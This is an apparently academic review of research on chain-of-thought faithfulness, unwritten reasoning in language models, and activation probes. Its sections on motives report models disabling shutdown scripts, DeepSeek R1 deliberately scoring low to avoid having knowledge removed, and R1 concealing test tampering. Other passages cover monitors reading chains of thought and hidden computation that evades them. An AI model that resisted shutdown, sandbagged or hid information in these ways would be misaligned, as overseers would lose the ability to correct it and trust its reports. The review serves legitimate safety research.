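In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding misleading hints, because a critic could say that such hints are artificial and show little about ordinary use. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer has to be yes and the other no, and asked 15 models each question ten times.

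In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of these responses, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those responses, it left out the point about hemispheres and argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense.

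Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one than on the other and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that kind. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These models are now old, and the low figures suggest the problem was already rare in the best of them.

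The contradictions suggest that the models were biased towards an answer and produced arguments to fit it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that reversing a question changes which facts a model recalls, and those facts lead it to a different answer. Each chain of thought might then be a fair record of how the model reached its answer, except that it would not mention the wording's effect on which facts came up. The researchers offer some evidence for the first explanation, including signs of the bias in the model's activations before it starts writing, but call that evidence preliminary.

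They call what they measured "behavioural faithfulness", which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation. A model that never contradicted itself could still write chains of thought unrelated to that computation.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

The second method changes the chain of thought instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had the model write a chain of thought, usually about four sentences long, then removed the end and asked for an answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer after reading only the first sentence, the later sentences probably did not determine it.

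The results varied widely between tasks. On algebra word problems, the model's answers with the full chain of reasoning and with no chain differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. The model got between 82% and 96% of those questions right without the chain, so it had little need for written reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's chain of thought. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what share of the population has at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model continued from the mistake and calculated 6%. Since 6% was not one of the options, it chose 4.67%. The model was evidently using the numbers in the chain of thought,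 even though the question still contained the right ones.

Two further tests checked whether something other than the meaning of the text was improving accuracy. Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not benefiting just from having more tokens. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at New York University later got dots to work in place of readable steps, so this result doesn't hold for every model. Lanham and colleagues also had a second model paraphrase the text without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, which counts against the original wording containing a private code.

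On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Larger models can answer more questions without written reasoning, so they depend on it less.

Truncation can also give a graded result instead of a yes or no. *LIFT* (2025) defines the effect of removing step *i* and everything after it as

log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

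where q is the question, a is the answer, r₁ to rₙ are the steps, and p is the probability the model gives to the answer. If that probability is 0.9 with the whole chain and 0.3 without the last two steps, the effect is log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. If it falls only to 0.85, the effect is about 0.06, and the last two steps hardly mattered.

These tests measure how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text describes the computation correctly. If a model reaches "Austin" through Texas before writing anything and then writes down those steps, the steps are accurate even though deleting them would not change the answer. Conversely, the Catalan program that adds 10 to each number depends on text that would mislead someone reading it literally. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine whether the text was accurate, because they had no independent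 way to observe the model's real reasoning.

### Steps that look important

Even when a chain of thought as a whole matters, it can be hard to tell which parts do. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps and checked whether a reader could have guessed it. For each step they calculated

A = Q − V.

V is the chance that the model reaches its eventual answer if it continues from the text before the step, and Q is the same chance if the text includes the step. Both were estimated by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point.

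In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in sentences that look equally important on the page. The first was about the setup of the problem, and the model's chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second was about the coordinates of one point. The model then found a wrong sign, and its chance of reaching that answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

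Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. For a small Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. They then asked other models to identify these steps from the text, and even the best model scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. Training helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, but only 8% to 16% in correct ones.

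A step can be necessary and still score low. If a model would always work out an intermediate result, writing that result down doesn't change the chance of reaching the answer, even though the answer may depend on the result. The measure shows where the outcome was still open, so it is more useful for finding turning points than for deciding which steps to trust.

### What silence and mention leave open

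Adding a hint to a question can show that the hint changed a model's answer, but not how. Suppose a model switches its answer to C after reading that a professor favours C, and its chain of thought doesn't mention the professor. It might have copied the professor's answer and made up an argument for it. Or the hint might have made it look harder at C, find a reason to prefer it and choose it for that reason. The model could write the same text in both cases.

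Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, partly separated these possibilities using only behavioural evidence. They collected chains of thought that models had written after seeing a hint but that did not mention it, then removed the hint from the question and kept the chain. Suppose a model gives answer C a probability of 10% with the plain question and its original chain of thought, and 45% with the plain question and the chain it wrote after seeing the hint. The second chain raises the probability by 35 points even though the hint is no longer there. To measure the hint's direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the original chain.

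In these experiments, chains of thought often carried part of the hint's influence, but how much varied with the hint. When the answer appeared in a block of data attached to the question, the hint's direct effect, which bypasses the chain of thought, was generally larger. This suggests that the models took the answer and justified it afterwards. When black squares marked the suggested option, more of the effect went through the chain of thought. In those cases the text helped cause the answer, but a reader still would not have learnt from it why the argument went the way it did.

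Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains that don't mention a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They had models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. With the other two kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference for the smaller models. Gemma could therefore mention the professor, but a mention in one chain probably doesn't help someone who reads only another. The model they used to detect mentions caught only 31% of those that people had identified. They repeated two of their other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's wording and got similar results.

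Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that it caused the answer either. A model may solve a problem properly and add at the end that the professor agrees. Du and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on moral dilemmas, with and without a hint about the verdict. The share of its chains of thought with at least one consequential step was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. In most cases the hint seems to have determined the answer before the model wrote anything, so even a sentence acknowledging the hint made no difference to the answer.

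### People's reports of their own reasons

Psychologists used hints in a similar way long before anyone tried them on language models. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving, and many then solved the problem in less than a minute. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the moving cord when he asked how they got the idea. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the helpful one, and they credited the useless one.

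Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed this study in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), along with several of their own. In one, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was by far the most popular. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing the actual cause. In support, they found that people who only heard a situation described tended to suggest the same reasons as those who had been in it.

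In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they defended a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

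These psychologists did not need to measure anything in people's brains to show that their explanations were wrong. They controlled what caused the behaviour, or knew what the person had chosen, and compared that with what the person said. But they learnt much less about the mental processes that had produced the behaviour. The stockings experiment does not show why position mattered, and Nisbett and Wilson could only guess that shoppers had looked from left to right and favoured what they saw last.

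The comparison with language models is closest when a model explains an answer it has already given, since the people in these studies had already acted. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their behavior correctly when the real cause was obvious and plausible. Something similar may be true of models that readily mention a leaked answer key.

### Whether a chain of thought explains an answer

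Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation unless someone has tested it. They set four conditions. Changing the steps should affect the conclusion, and the conclusion should really depend on the reasoning given. The text should include all the critical causes, though not every internal operation. The reasoning should also be sound by the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law. They acknowledge that the last condition is not strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

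In one of their examples, a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13, and the prompt falsely states that these add up to 32. If the model does the geometry correctly and then writes 32 without mentioning the prompt, most of its chain of thought is true and relevant, but the reader can't see what caused the step that determined the answer.

They are partly concerned about how other researchers use chains of thought. In a revised version of their survey, 21.7% of papers treat the chain of thought as an account of the model's reasoning, slightly below the earlier estimate. This figure includes only papers whose main method or safety claims depend on treating it that way. They still recommend reading chains of thought to communicate with models and monitor them.

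In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) object to calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning". They draw on their group's experiments, which trained small models on step-by-step records of a search program solving planning problems. The records followed strict rules, so software could check every line a model wrote. Models often reached correct plans after invalid steps, and the validity of the steps was only loosely related to the correctness of the plan. Some models trained on nonsensical or irrelevant records did as well as or better than those trained on correct ones.

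This shows that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but not that this is usual in models trained on vast amounts of ordinary writing. The television question is evidence that it isn't usual, since changing one number changed the calculation just as a reader would expect. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". But the same article describes a 2025 study of openly available models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers, which is evidence against reading every step as a thought.

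Levy and colleagues take a position between these two. They compare the text to notes on a whiteboard and regard the tokens as working state, meaning the information a process needs to continue. Working state only has to be useful for what comes next, so it need not record what has already happened, as a log does. Many different computations could have produced the same notes.

Working state can still be informative. Someone adding two long numbers on paper writes carried digits to help with the next column, but those digits also reveal a lot about the method. Levy and colleagues leave open whether ordinary language can be working state and a faithful explanation at once.

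### Evidence that the text is informative

If chains of thought and other explanations had nothing to do with how models decide, they should not help people predict what models will do. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the models' behaviour. It also points out that such studies are difficult because people may ignore the explanation and predict the answer from their own knowledge.

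*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) addresses this by comparing language models' predictions with and without the explanation. Explanations improved accuracy for every model tested, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. For example, a predictor that was right 70 times out of 100 without explanations might be right 80 times with them. The conclusion also held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

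Explanations therefore contain information about how models decide. They can help predict decisions without describing the mechanism, just as "I always take the motorway" helps predict a driver's route without explaining the preference. But two-thirds of the errors remained, so someone who relied on the explanations would still often mispredict the model.

The tasks in hint tests may also make chains of thought look worse than they are. A model can take in a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C" without writing anything, so it has no need to mention it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). In one, an email said that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a puzzle, which asked how long a piece of pasta had been if a donkey had eaten 3 inches and had 8 inches left. The solution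 was 11, so the answer was 15.

METR gave three models such clues along with maths problems the models could not solve unaided. The problems were not multiple choice, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. In 21,272 attempts where the clue was too complex to use without writing out the reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor admitted using the clue. Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year. As Du and colleagues summarise it, reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well.

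METR used a looser standard than most hint studies. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, later add 7, and answer 23. The usual test would call this unfaithful because the model misstates where the numbers came from. METR counted such a response as faithful in a relaxed sense because the text showed the calculation. This standard may be enough for someone trying to catch a model using forbidden information.

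METR also built a detector that read the chain of thought without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it had not. If models used a clue in only one attempt in a thousand, there would be about 38 false alarms for each real case. METR had to use an unusual prompt to get models to rely on the clues, because they normally ignored many of them. A model that used a clue without such encouragement might write about it differently.

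METR expects dangerous plans, such as covert sabotage, to be complex enough that models will benefit from writing them out. That seems plausible for a plan with many dependent steps. The argument applies less to simple influences, such as a job applicant's race. A model could act on these as easily as it follows a professor's suggestion, without mentioning them.

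## Behavioural tests of reasoning that is never written down

Hint tests can show that a chain of thought left something out. Researchers can also stop a model from writing a chain of thought and see what it can still do. If it answers questions that take several steps, it must have carried out those steps, or something equivalent, without writing them down. Researchers can reach this conclusion without looking inside the model, provided they can rule out easier ways of getting the answers.

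### Answering at once

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, so the model has to combine two facts and answer immediately, without writing out any steps. In one three-step question, models had to give the birth year of the actor who won the best actor Oscar for a film released in (1900 + Michael Faraday's age at death). Faraday died at 75, Jack Nicholson won for a film from 1975, and Nicholson was born in 1937.

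Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step ones correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 17% and 5%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Newer models may well do better. The number of steps may not be the main obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.5 got more than 75% of four-step questions right when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question.

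A correct answer isn't always evidence of reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" appear together in many documents, so a model could answer correctly without using her year of birth. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. This rule would clearly exclude the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, because "Dallas" and "Austin" so often appear together.

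Greenblatt instead combined largely unrelated facts, such as facts about a death and the periodic table. The questions also had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. If Gemini guessed at that rate whenever it couldn't work out a two-step answer, only about 3 of every 46 correct answers would be lucky guesses. Opus 4's 5% score on three-step questions, however, is no better than guessing. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated its scores at a bit less than 10%.

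Invented facts provide a stricter test. Suppose a researcher trains a model on the statement that an imaginary woman's favourite element is tungsten, then asks for the atomic number of her favourite element. No earlier document can have linked her name to 74. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) found that models could combine one invented fact with one they already knew, but failed when both were invented. The successes are very good evidence of silent reasoning, but the failures are harder to interpret because, as Greenblatt points out, facts learnt in a short period of extra training seem to behave differently from those learnt originally.

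Knowing the separate facts is not enough. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models that could almost always give a person's year of birth, but mostly did little better than chance when the question required a second step. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, got about 50% right, and their advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

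This design can verify a rough claim about route. The first question identifies radon only through Tesla's age at death, so a model that reliably answers such questions must be using that information somehow. The evidence about content is weaker, because the model might get from Tesla to radon without representing the number 86 separately. As with the Texan towns, a high score doesn't rule out a shortcut on any particular question.

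### Dots and counting

Filler tokens are irrelevant text, such as a row of dots, that researchers insert before the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain steps towards the answer. But the model runs all its layers at each filler token and can use the results at later tokens. It can therefore do more calculations in parallel, though it gains no extra layers for calculations that must be done in sequence.

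Adding dots did not improve the performance of the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) reports later experiments at New York University in which dots helped small transformers, but only after special training on problems that split into parallel parts. More recent models benefit from filler without such training. When Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones.

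*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found similar gains on puzzles that required no outside knowledge. In one, the first quantity is 51, the second is twice the first minus 21, and the answer is three times the second minus 79, so the model has to find 81 and then 164. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these puzzles without filler and 61% with it. Filler placed before the question did not help on the tasks tested. This is consistent with the model using the extra tokens to work on the question, which it can't do before the question appears.

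Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that filler tokens improved performance by up to 13 percentage points. Filler also allowed Claude Opus 4.5 to satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule without getting worse at its main task, so a model can use unwritten computation for a second purpose that a reader would not notice.

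One experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows that better scores don't always mean more reasoning. They gave a Qwen model multiplication problems without worked examples, and altered its internal computation so that the filler tokens couldn't draw on the question or anything else before them. The filler still helped, even though the model can't have been using it to work on the question. The benefit may have come from a change in the tokens' positions or in where the model directed its attention. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because it improves whether or not the model uses the filler to work on the question.

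### Changing the situation to test a motive

A model could carry out the same unwritten steps for many different reasons, so claims about its motives need a different kind of test. The investigator lists the motives that could explain an action, works out how the model would act under each one if the situation changed, then changes the situation and observes what the model does.

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a command to shut down their computer while working on maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the rival explanation that the models didn't know whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown.

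The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. When it requested the third problem, it received a warning that the next request would shut the machine down, so a model that obeyed could not finish. They counted a run as compliant only if the model made that next request immediately. This standard is strict because a model that looked at a file before complying would fail. They ran each version 1,000 times.

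| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

Gemini did not resist again when threatened with being wiped, and it did not resist after finishing its work. It should have done both if it had resisted mainly to survive. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs of each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that this experiment provides little evidence that models value survival for its own sake, although they did not rule out a mild preference for it.

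A commenter objected that the models may not have been confused. They might have correctly seen that a shutdown would stop them from finishing the task, and resisted for that reason, but given more weight to an explicit order to allow it. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. It is evidence against the models valuing survival as an end in itself, but much weaker evidence against them resisting shutdown in order to finish a task.

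The result also depends on the wording. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance*, one prompt ranked allowing shutdown above "literally any other instruction", but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown script. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wordings and agreed that they worked less well than their own. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. They too describe the models as interfering to complete the task, so the two groups don't seem to disagree about whether survival is the motive. But instructions that mean the same thing to a person can have very different effects on a model, so it is risky to infer a motive from one wording.

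Aditya and Gerson give an example of how this could mislead an investigator in *Why did my model do that?*. They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test along with a file stating that any model scoring above 50% would have knowledge removed instead of being released. R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, apparently on purpose. Its chain of thought suggested that it believed the user wanted a low score. Adding a sentence that the goal was to measure its maximum ability reduced the rate only to 34.9%, which might have looked like evidence of self-preservation. But R1 had noticed the sentence and found reasons to discount it. A more thorough rewrite reduced R1's rate to 4.2% and o3's to zero.

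Aditya and Gerson took this to mean that the low scores came from confusion about what the user wanted. But the rewrite also marked the warning as something models were not supposed to see, so it may have worked partly as a hint to ignore the consequences. In a comment on *Why did my model do that?*, one author regretted wording the conclusion so strongly for o3, whose full chain of thought they could not read.

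Aditya and Gerson also found a case where changing one detail suggested an unexpected motive. R1 found a note explaining that someone had secretly made a test too easy, to keep the model from being used for weapons. It then had to report anything suspicious. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4% when it came from an employee. The note's source affected other models' behaviour much less. R1 was about as likely to doubt the note in both versions, so greater trust in its own notes doesn't seem to explain the difference. Aditya and Gerson tentatively concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self.

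One motive can also hide the effect of another. The model Kimi K2.5 sometimes warned investors that a company was selling surveillance tools in Myanmar. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference at first, but it reduced the warnings somewhat once Aditya and Gerson had removed several other reasons for concern. An investigator who changed one thing at a time would have wrongly concluded that the country didn't matter. Aditya and Gerson's *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends making the user's wishes clear, avoiding cues that suggest the behaviour under study, and using realistic situations.

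Software can now run many of these investigations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to see what causes it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, Gemma made the error in only one of 30 attempts. Each investigation costs one or two dollars. The researchers also asked a separate model to predict what such edits would do, and giving it tools for reading Gemma's activations did not improve its predictions.

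This is a strong argument for using behavioural methods to find out what affects a model's output. Here they verify a limited route claim, that the names contributed to the error, but they don't show what the model did with the names. Changing the prompt is better at ruling out candidate motives than at proving one, since the real motive may be one that nobody thought of.

### Asking a model to describe what it did

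The third design starts with a procedure the researchers already know. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks without writing any reasoning, then asked them to explain what they had done.

In one task, the prompt contains two tables, one giving each Greek letter a number and the other giving each number a colour. If alpha is 14, beta is 9 and 5 is green, the correct response to "alpha, beta" is "green". The model has to subtract the smaller number from the larger, but the instructions never mention subtraction. The tables change every time, so a model that does well on new ones has presumably learnt to subtract. The other tasks are sorting numbers, solving chess puzzles and playing a made-up board game in which a piece can capture only from certain squares.

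The models generally invented incorrect reasons for their answers. In the board game, for instance, they learnt to make good moves but described rules that did not exist. They sometimes explained the sorting task correctly, but this is weak evidence that they had any access to the procedure, because increasing order is the obvious guess and they could see the sorted list when they explained it.

In a variation on the table task, the rule was to add the two numbers. The models often described this rule correctly after training, but the researchers found that the models had guessed addition about as often before training. A correct description is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what the model, or anyone else, would have guessed.

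Other models might still be able to describe their silent reasoning. The ones that failed were small, and the researchers had trained them so narrowly that they sometimes struggled with slight changes to a task. In the chess experiment, training also damaged their ability to write coherent explanations. Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a simpler form of self-report. They trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer, and the models improved even on hint tests, which had not been part of the training. Karvonen and colleagues did not claim that the models were observing their own internal states, since a model could learn to make such predictions as an outsider would, without access to those states.

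In the table task, the model's success on new tables, rather than its description, verifies how it reaches its answers. Even that success supports only the claim that it computes something equivalent to the difference. The design is most useful for testing whether a model's descriptions of its reasoning can be trusted. If they proved reliable on many known procedures, they would be stronger evidence when the procedure was unknown. The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on them, and none of these tasks involved a motive that the model might conceal.

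### Hidden training data, untried prompts and suspicion

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that claims of reasoning by language models currently fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific statement be refutable. Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether the data already contained an answer, perhaps reworded or in another language. Companies also update their models, which may make it impossible to repeat an experiment. People who report discoveries often don't publish the full conversation or their failed attempts. Mossel wants researchers to release the training code, a searchable copy of the data, the model and the transcripts.

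Mossel's argument is mainly about claims that models have made scientific discoveries, and it applies less well to the tests described here. A researcher who uses invented facts or random numbers doesn't need to see the training data to know that it didn't contain the answer. Anyone can repeat a test on a model with published weights, because a downloaded copy stays the same. Mossel also cites a study in which changing the names or numbers in maths problems made older models do much worse. If evidence like that can count against a claim of reasoning, the claim can be refuted even if the training data is secret. The objection has more force for questions about real facts put to a company's private model, such as Greenblatt's.

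Using new numbers rules out a memorised answer, but the model may still have memorised the method. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that models may be doing "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning, in which they piece together steps from similar problems. A model that solved the equation puzzle this way would still have had to find 81 before it could find 164. Whether to call this reasoning depends partly on how the word is defined, and doesn't affect the claim that the model performed a calculation it did not write down.

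Every behavioural test also uses a limited number of prompts, a problem familiar from Block's lookup machine. If a model never resists shutdown in 1,000 runs of one prompt, its true rate of resistance on that prompt is probably below about 0.3%, but it might resist far more often in a situation nobody tested.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it suspects a test. In 33% of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the original instructions, its chain of thought raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The figure was 89% when it had received an advance warning. A model that doesn't believe the threat is real gives little evidence about how it would respond to a real one. Aditya and Gerson checked for this by comparing runs in which Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test with runs in which it didn't, and found nearly the same behaviour in both.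 But if Kimi also suspected a test in some of the runs where it didn't mention one, the two groups could look alike even though suspicion had changed its behaviour.

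## Evidence from reading a model's activations

In runs where a model doesn't mention a test, its activations may still contain signs that it suspects one. These activations consist of thousands of numbers, and the hard part is working out what they represent.

### Probes

The simplest tool for this is the probe, a small classifier. The standard version computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where h is the activation, w is an equally long list of weights and b is a single number. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns that total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples that have some property and close to 0 for examples that don't.

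In a model whose activations contain only two numbers, true sentences such as "Paris is in France" might produce activations near (1, 2), and false ones such as "Paris is in Spain" activations near (−1, −2). At (1, 2), a probe with w = (1, 2) and b = 0 computes a total of (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5, so p = sigmoid(5), or about 0.993. At (−1, −2), the total is −5 and p is about 0.007. The total is zero along a straight line, and p depends only on which side of that line an activation lies and how far away it is.

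If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which a feature such as tense never varied. Tense couldn't help with the task, but probes could still recover it from the models' activations.

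The probe might also have learnt the task by itself, with little help from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving each word an arbitrary label and training a second probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so any success must come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels, the 95% is weak evidence about the model. It would be much stronger evidence if the score on arbitrary labels were only 60%. Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with random weights, or check how well a classifier does with only the input text.

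### Truth probes and the word "not"

Early truth probes had a fault that these controls might not reveal. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to recognise true statements on topics such as cities and chemical elements, and the classifiers were usually right on topics they had not been trained on. But Herrmann and Levinstein found that detectors of this kind failed on sentences containing "not".

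The two-number model shows how this can happen. Suppose the true sentence "Paris is not in Spain" produces an activation near (1, −2), and the false sentence "Paris is not in France" produces one near (−1, 2). The first number is positive whenever the sentence is true. The second is positive whenever Paris is in the country named, even if the sentence contains "not". For sentences without "not", the two numbers always have the same sign, so those sentences give the probe no basis for distinguishing them. The probe therefore gives the true sentence about Spain a total of 1 − 4 = −3, or a probability of about 0.05, and gives the false sentence about France a probability of about 0.95.

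Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported a similar structure in several real models in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that separated true from false sentences, whether affirmative or negated, and another whose relation to truth reversed when the sentence was negated. They addressed this by training the probe on both kinds of sentence. In the example, this would produce a probe such as w = (3, 0), which doesn't use the second number and gives every true sentence a score of about 0.95.

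The repair depended on someone thinking to try negated sentences, and it leaves the other possible confusions that Herrmann and Levinstein described.

### When the answer becomes readable

Probes can also show when information appears. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early in a chain of thought they could read a model's final answer from its activations, and compared this with when the text made the answer clear. Two large models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

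The researchers predicted the final answer in three ways from the same unfinished chain of thought. They applied a probe to the model's activations. In forced answering, they interrupted the model and made it choose an option immediately. Finally, they gave a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the text so far and had it judge whether the model had settled on an answer. The monitor could decline to choose, which discouraged it from solving the question itself.

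On the easier questions, the probe and forced answering were often right from the start, while the monitor could not name the answer until later. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to option B as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question. Its confidence did not change while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the harder questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

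The researchers measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain of thought. A value near zero means they rose together. For R1, the value was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227, so a fair amount of its writing on hard questions also lagged behind its activations.

On the same questions, the probe could read the answer earlier in larger versions of R1. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall from memory.

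Boppana and colleagues call the lagging text "performative", but they do not mean that the models are being deceptive, according to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary on the website of Goodfire, where most of the researchers work. Training rewards a correct final answer and does not penalize a model for writing more than it needs.

Some of the text did reflect real uncertainty. Of 522 R1 chains on the easier questions, 215 had a probe confidence of at least 90% from start to finish. Changes of course, such as "wait" followed by a correction, appeared about twice per hundred steps in those chains, compared with about four and a half times in the others. On a question about Python, R1 first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2, then its text identified the question as being about Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together. But across models and tasks, the researchers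 found no consistent pattern of the probe's prediction shifting just before or just after the text did.

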